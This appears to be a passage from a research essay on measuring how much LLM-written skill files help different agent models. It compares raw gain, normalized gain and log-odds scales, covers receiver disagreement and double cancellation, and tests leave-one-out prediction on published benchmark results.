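*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* comes closer to comparing artefacts directly. Five models wrote skill files for six receivers in five kinds of work, including web search and spreadsheet editing. Each writer worked from records of the receiver's own earlier attempts, so we can rank the writers but not individual files. When I compare the writers in pairs and leave out ties, receivers agree on the better writer in only 54% of cases, from 51% in web search to 62% in software engineering.

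 Many of the differences between writers were only a point or two, so noise probably explains much of the disagreement.

All six receivers in the same paper were also tested with two fixed spreadsheet files. The file based on GPT-5.4's records helped every one of them. The file based on the records of a much weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, helped some and harmed others, and GPT-5.4 lost 2.0 points with it. The first file might still rank above the second for all six, but the second ranks above no file for only some of them. Switching from points to normalized gain (g) or log-odds would not remove that difference, because a loss is negative on all three scales. GPT-5.4's loss is weak evidence, though, because the scores imply about 600 attempts per condition, and chance could easily produce a two-point fall at that sample size.

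*Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reversal. On 200 spreadsheet tasks, one skill file raised GPT-5.4 from 59.0% to 67.5% but lowered GPT-5.4-mini from 48.0% to 39.5%. Each change is about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the runs as independent, and the reversal disappears if either is due to chance. The even weaker GPT-4.1-mini rose from 15.5% to 25.5%, so weakness alone doesn't explain the harm. Lan and colleagues think strong models supply inspection and checking steps that the file leaves out. When they rewrote skills to spell out such steps for a weak agent, the new versions helped the strong agent too.

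Receivers can also disagree because the artefacts are about equally useful. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, tested four versions of a set of skill files with nine model configurations on 56 data-science tasks. All the versions contained a basic procedure, and some added worked examples, reference notes or both. Excluding ties, pairs of receivers agreed on which version was better 48% of the time. But the versions' average pass rates ranged only from 67.3% to 68.5%, and the models scored 68.3% with no file and 66.9% with irrelevant instructions about office supplies.

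Receivers are therefore more likely to agree on a ranking when the artefacts differ more in usefulness. Gains on SkillsBench tasks range from zero to more than 70 points, so even noisy receivers will agree on the order of many pairs. An evaluator choosing between two similar files shouldn't expect as much agreement.

### Which disagreements a new scale can remove

When receivers disagree about the size of a benefit, the scale may be responsible. Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. Both are increases of 10 km/h, but the first saves about twice as much time, and it is valid to measure the benefit on either scale.

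An interaction, in statistics, is a case where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a file's benefit depends on the receiver. Following Loftus, psychologists call an interaction removable if some rescaling of the scores makes it vanish. The rescaling may stretch or squeeze the scale, but a higher score must stay higher. Here is a removable case, with two invented files tested on the same tasks:

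| Receiver | Alone | With file A | With file B | Raw gains (A, B) | Log-odds gains (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 20% | 40% | 10, 30 | 0.81, 1.79 |
| Strong | 50% | 69% | 86% | 19, 36 | 0.81, 1.79 |

In points, both files help the strong receiver more. In log-odds, each file helps both receivers equally. Both receivers prefer B on either scale.

The next table shows a reversal from Huang's results:

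| Receiver | Alone | With worked examples | With reference notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.1% | 51.8% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% |

GPT-4o-mini did better with the notes and Gemini with the examples. Any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher preserves both rankings, so this interaction is non-removable. The baselines are also close, which matters because if one receiver were much stronger, the reversal might arise from one version helping with easy tasks and the other with hard ones.

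The reversal may still be due to chance, since it rests on a difference of four tasks for GPT-4o-mini and three for Gemini. Nine receivers and four versions give 216 ways to compare two receivers on two versions, so chance will produce some reversals. Loftus also assumes that no true pass rate is exactly 0% or 100%. If a strong receiver passes every task with both files, no rescaling can separate them, but a harder test might.

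Even when every receiver prefers the same file, we can sometimes show that no scale would make the benefits equal. Loftus describes a test called double cancellation, which needs at least three receivers and three conditions. With his numbers, it works like this:

| Receiver | Alone | With file A | With file B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Middling | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Weak | 10% | 35% | 55% |

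In this example, no scale exists on which each file adds the same amount for every receiver. The strong receiver with A beats the middling one with B (70% against 65%), and the middling receiver alone beats the weak one with A (45% against 35%). On such a scale, adding these two inequalities and cancelling the terms common to both sides would imply that the strong receiver alone beats the weak one with B, but it scores lower (50% against 55%). The strong standard of comparability therefore fails here for every possible formula, although the weak standard holds. With real data, an evaluator would need to check that the failure is larger than sampling error.

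### Do weaker models gain more?

In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on about 1,000 tasks built from 500 public skills. They conclude that skills have a larger effect on smaller models, citing comparisons within model families. For example, GPT-5.4 nano gained 18.9 points, while the full GPT-5.4 gained 13.9.

That difference nearly disappears in log-odds, where the two gains are 0.98 and 0.96, and g is slightly higher for the larger model (0.54 against 0.51). Among Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained more points than Opus 4.8 (19.7 against 16.2) but had a lower g (0.55 against 0.69) and a lower log-odds gain (1.07 against 1.36).

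Across all 19 models, those with higher baselines tended to gain more, even in raw points. The correlation between baseline and raw gain is +0.63, but it falls to +0.18 without two Nemotron models, which started lowest and gained only 5.5 and 8.2 points. So the finding about families doesn't extend to weak models in general.

Other studies don't settle the matter. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* found that usefulness didn't depend on a model's size or baseline strength. In *FinSkillBench*, GPT-4.1 gained 0.405 on a 0-to-1 scale and GPT-5.4 gained 0.091, but Phi-4 and Grok-4 couldn't use the files at all. *SkillForgeBench* reports the opposite pattern under strict scoring and similar gains under loose scoring. Huang found no reliable difference between compact, frontier and reasoning models, but that is weak evidence about useful files, because none of the versions reliably helped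 any of the models.

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, grades the evidence that weaker models show larger relative gains at only C on a scale from A to D. The studies use different harnesses, let the model use different amounts of text and define gains differently. The survey also warns that the pattern can reverse for rare, specialized skills, which strong models may find and use more reliably. It seems better to ask which files help weak models more, on a stated scale, than to look for a general rule.

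### When the formula decides the ranking

Raw gain, g and log-odds gain always rank artefacts alike for one receiver on one set of tasks, but they can disagree when each artefact has its own tasks. In Li and colleagues' results by field, skill files raised the average score on finance and economics tasks from 19.1% to 33.3%. Finance ranks fifth of the eight fields by raw gain, fourth by log-odds gain and last by g. The average score on mathematics tasks rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Mathematics ranks last by raw gain and log-odds gain but narrowly ahead of finance by g.

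Averaging over receivers can also change the order of artefacts, even on identical tasks. Suppose file A takes a weak receiver from 10% to 20% and a strong one from 80% to 85%, while file B takes them to 12% and 90%. File A has the higher average raw gain (7.5 points against 6), but B has the higher average g (0.26 against 0.18). The weak receiver improves more with A and the strong one with B, and the formula determines which receiver's result counts for more. An evaluator should check each receiver's ranking before averaging.

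### Predicting a receiver that was left out

A correction is useful if it lets an evaluator predict what an artefact will do for a receiver that hasn't tried it. To test this, the evaluator leaves out one receiver, averages the other receivers' gains, and adds that average to the left-out receiver's baseline. The evaluator then compares this predicted assisted score with the actual one, and repeats the test for every receiver and each formula. The predictions must all be in percentage points, because an error of 0.1 in g and an error of 0.1 logits aren't comparable.

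The table shows the results of this test on published averages, where each experiment's whole collection of files counts as one artefact. The figures are typical errors (root mean square) in percentage points. The last column shows the error from ignoring the baseline and predicting that the left-out receiver will reach the others' average assisted score.

| Experiment | Constant raw gain | Constant g | Constant log-odds gain | Same assisted score |
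|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, 18 agents | 6.4 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 11.8 |
| SkillAudit, 6 agents | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| *SkillForgeBench*, strict scoring, 8 models | 4.9 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |
| *SkillForgeBench*, loose scoring, 8 models | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 19 models | 4.8 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 14.3 |

No formula is best in every case. Log-odds gain does much better than the others under SkillForgeBench's strict scoring, while raw gain does best under its loose scoring and in the 19-model study. The differences in SkillsBench are too small to matter. In the 19-model study, much of the error for g comes from the two Nemotron models, but without them the error is still 5.3 points for g, compared with 3.9 for raw gain.

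An evaluator with results for individual files can run a stricter version, predicting the left-out receiver's gain from each file separately. The same data can test rankings. For every pair of files, the evaluator predicts that the left-out receiver will gain more from the one that helped the others more, and counts how often this is right. That rate should be compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and with how often a second run of the same receiver ranks the two files in the same order as the first. If the other receivers predict the ranking as well as a second run does, there is little sign of a receiver-by-artefact term.

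Tests of a correction should leave out related receivers together. In Han and colleagues' analysis, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and the same model in OpenHands had a concordance of 0.931. Predicting one from a group that contains the other would therefore overstate how well any correction works for an unfamiliar model.
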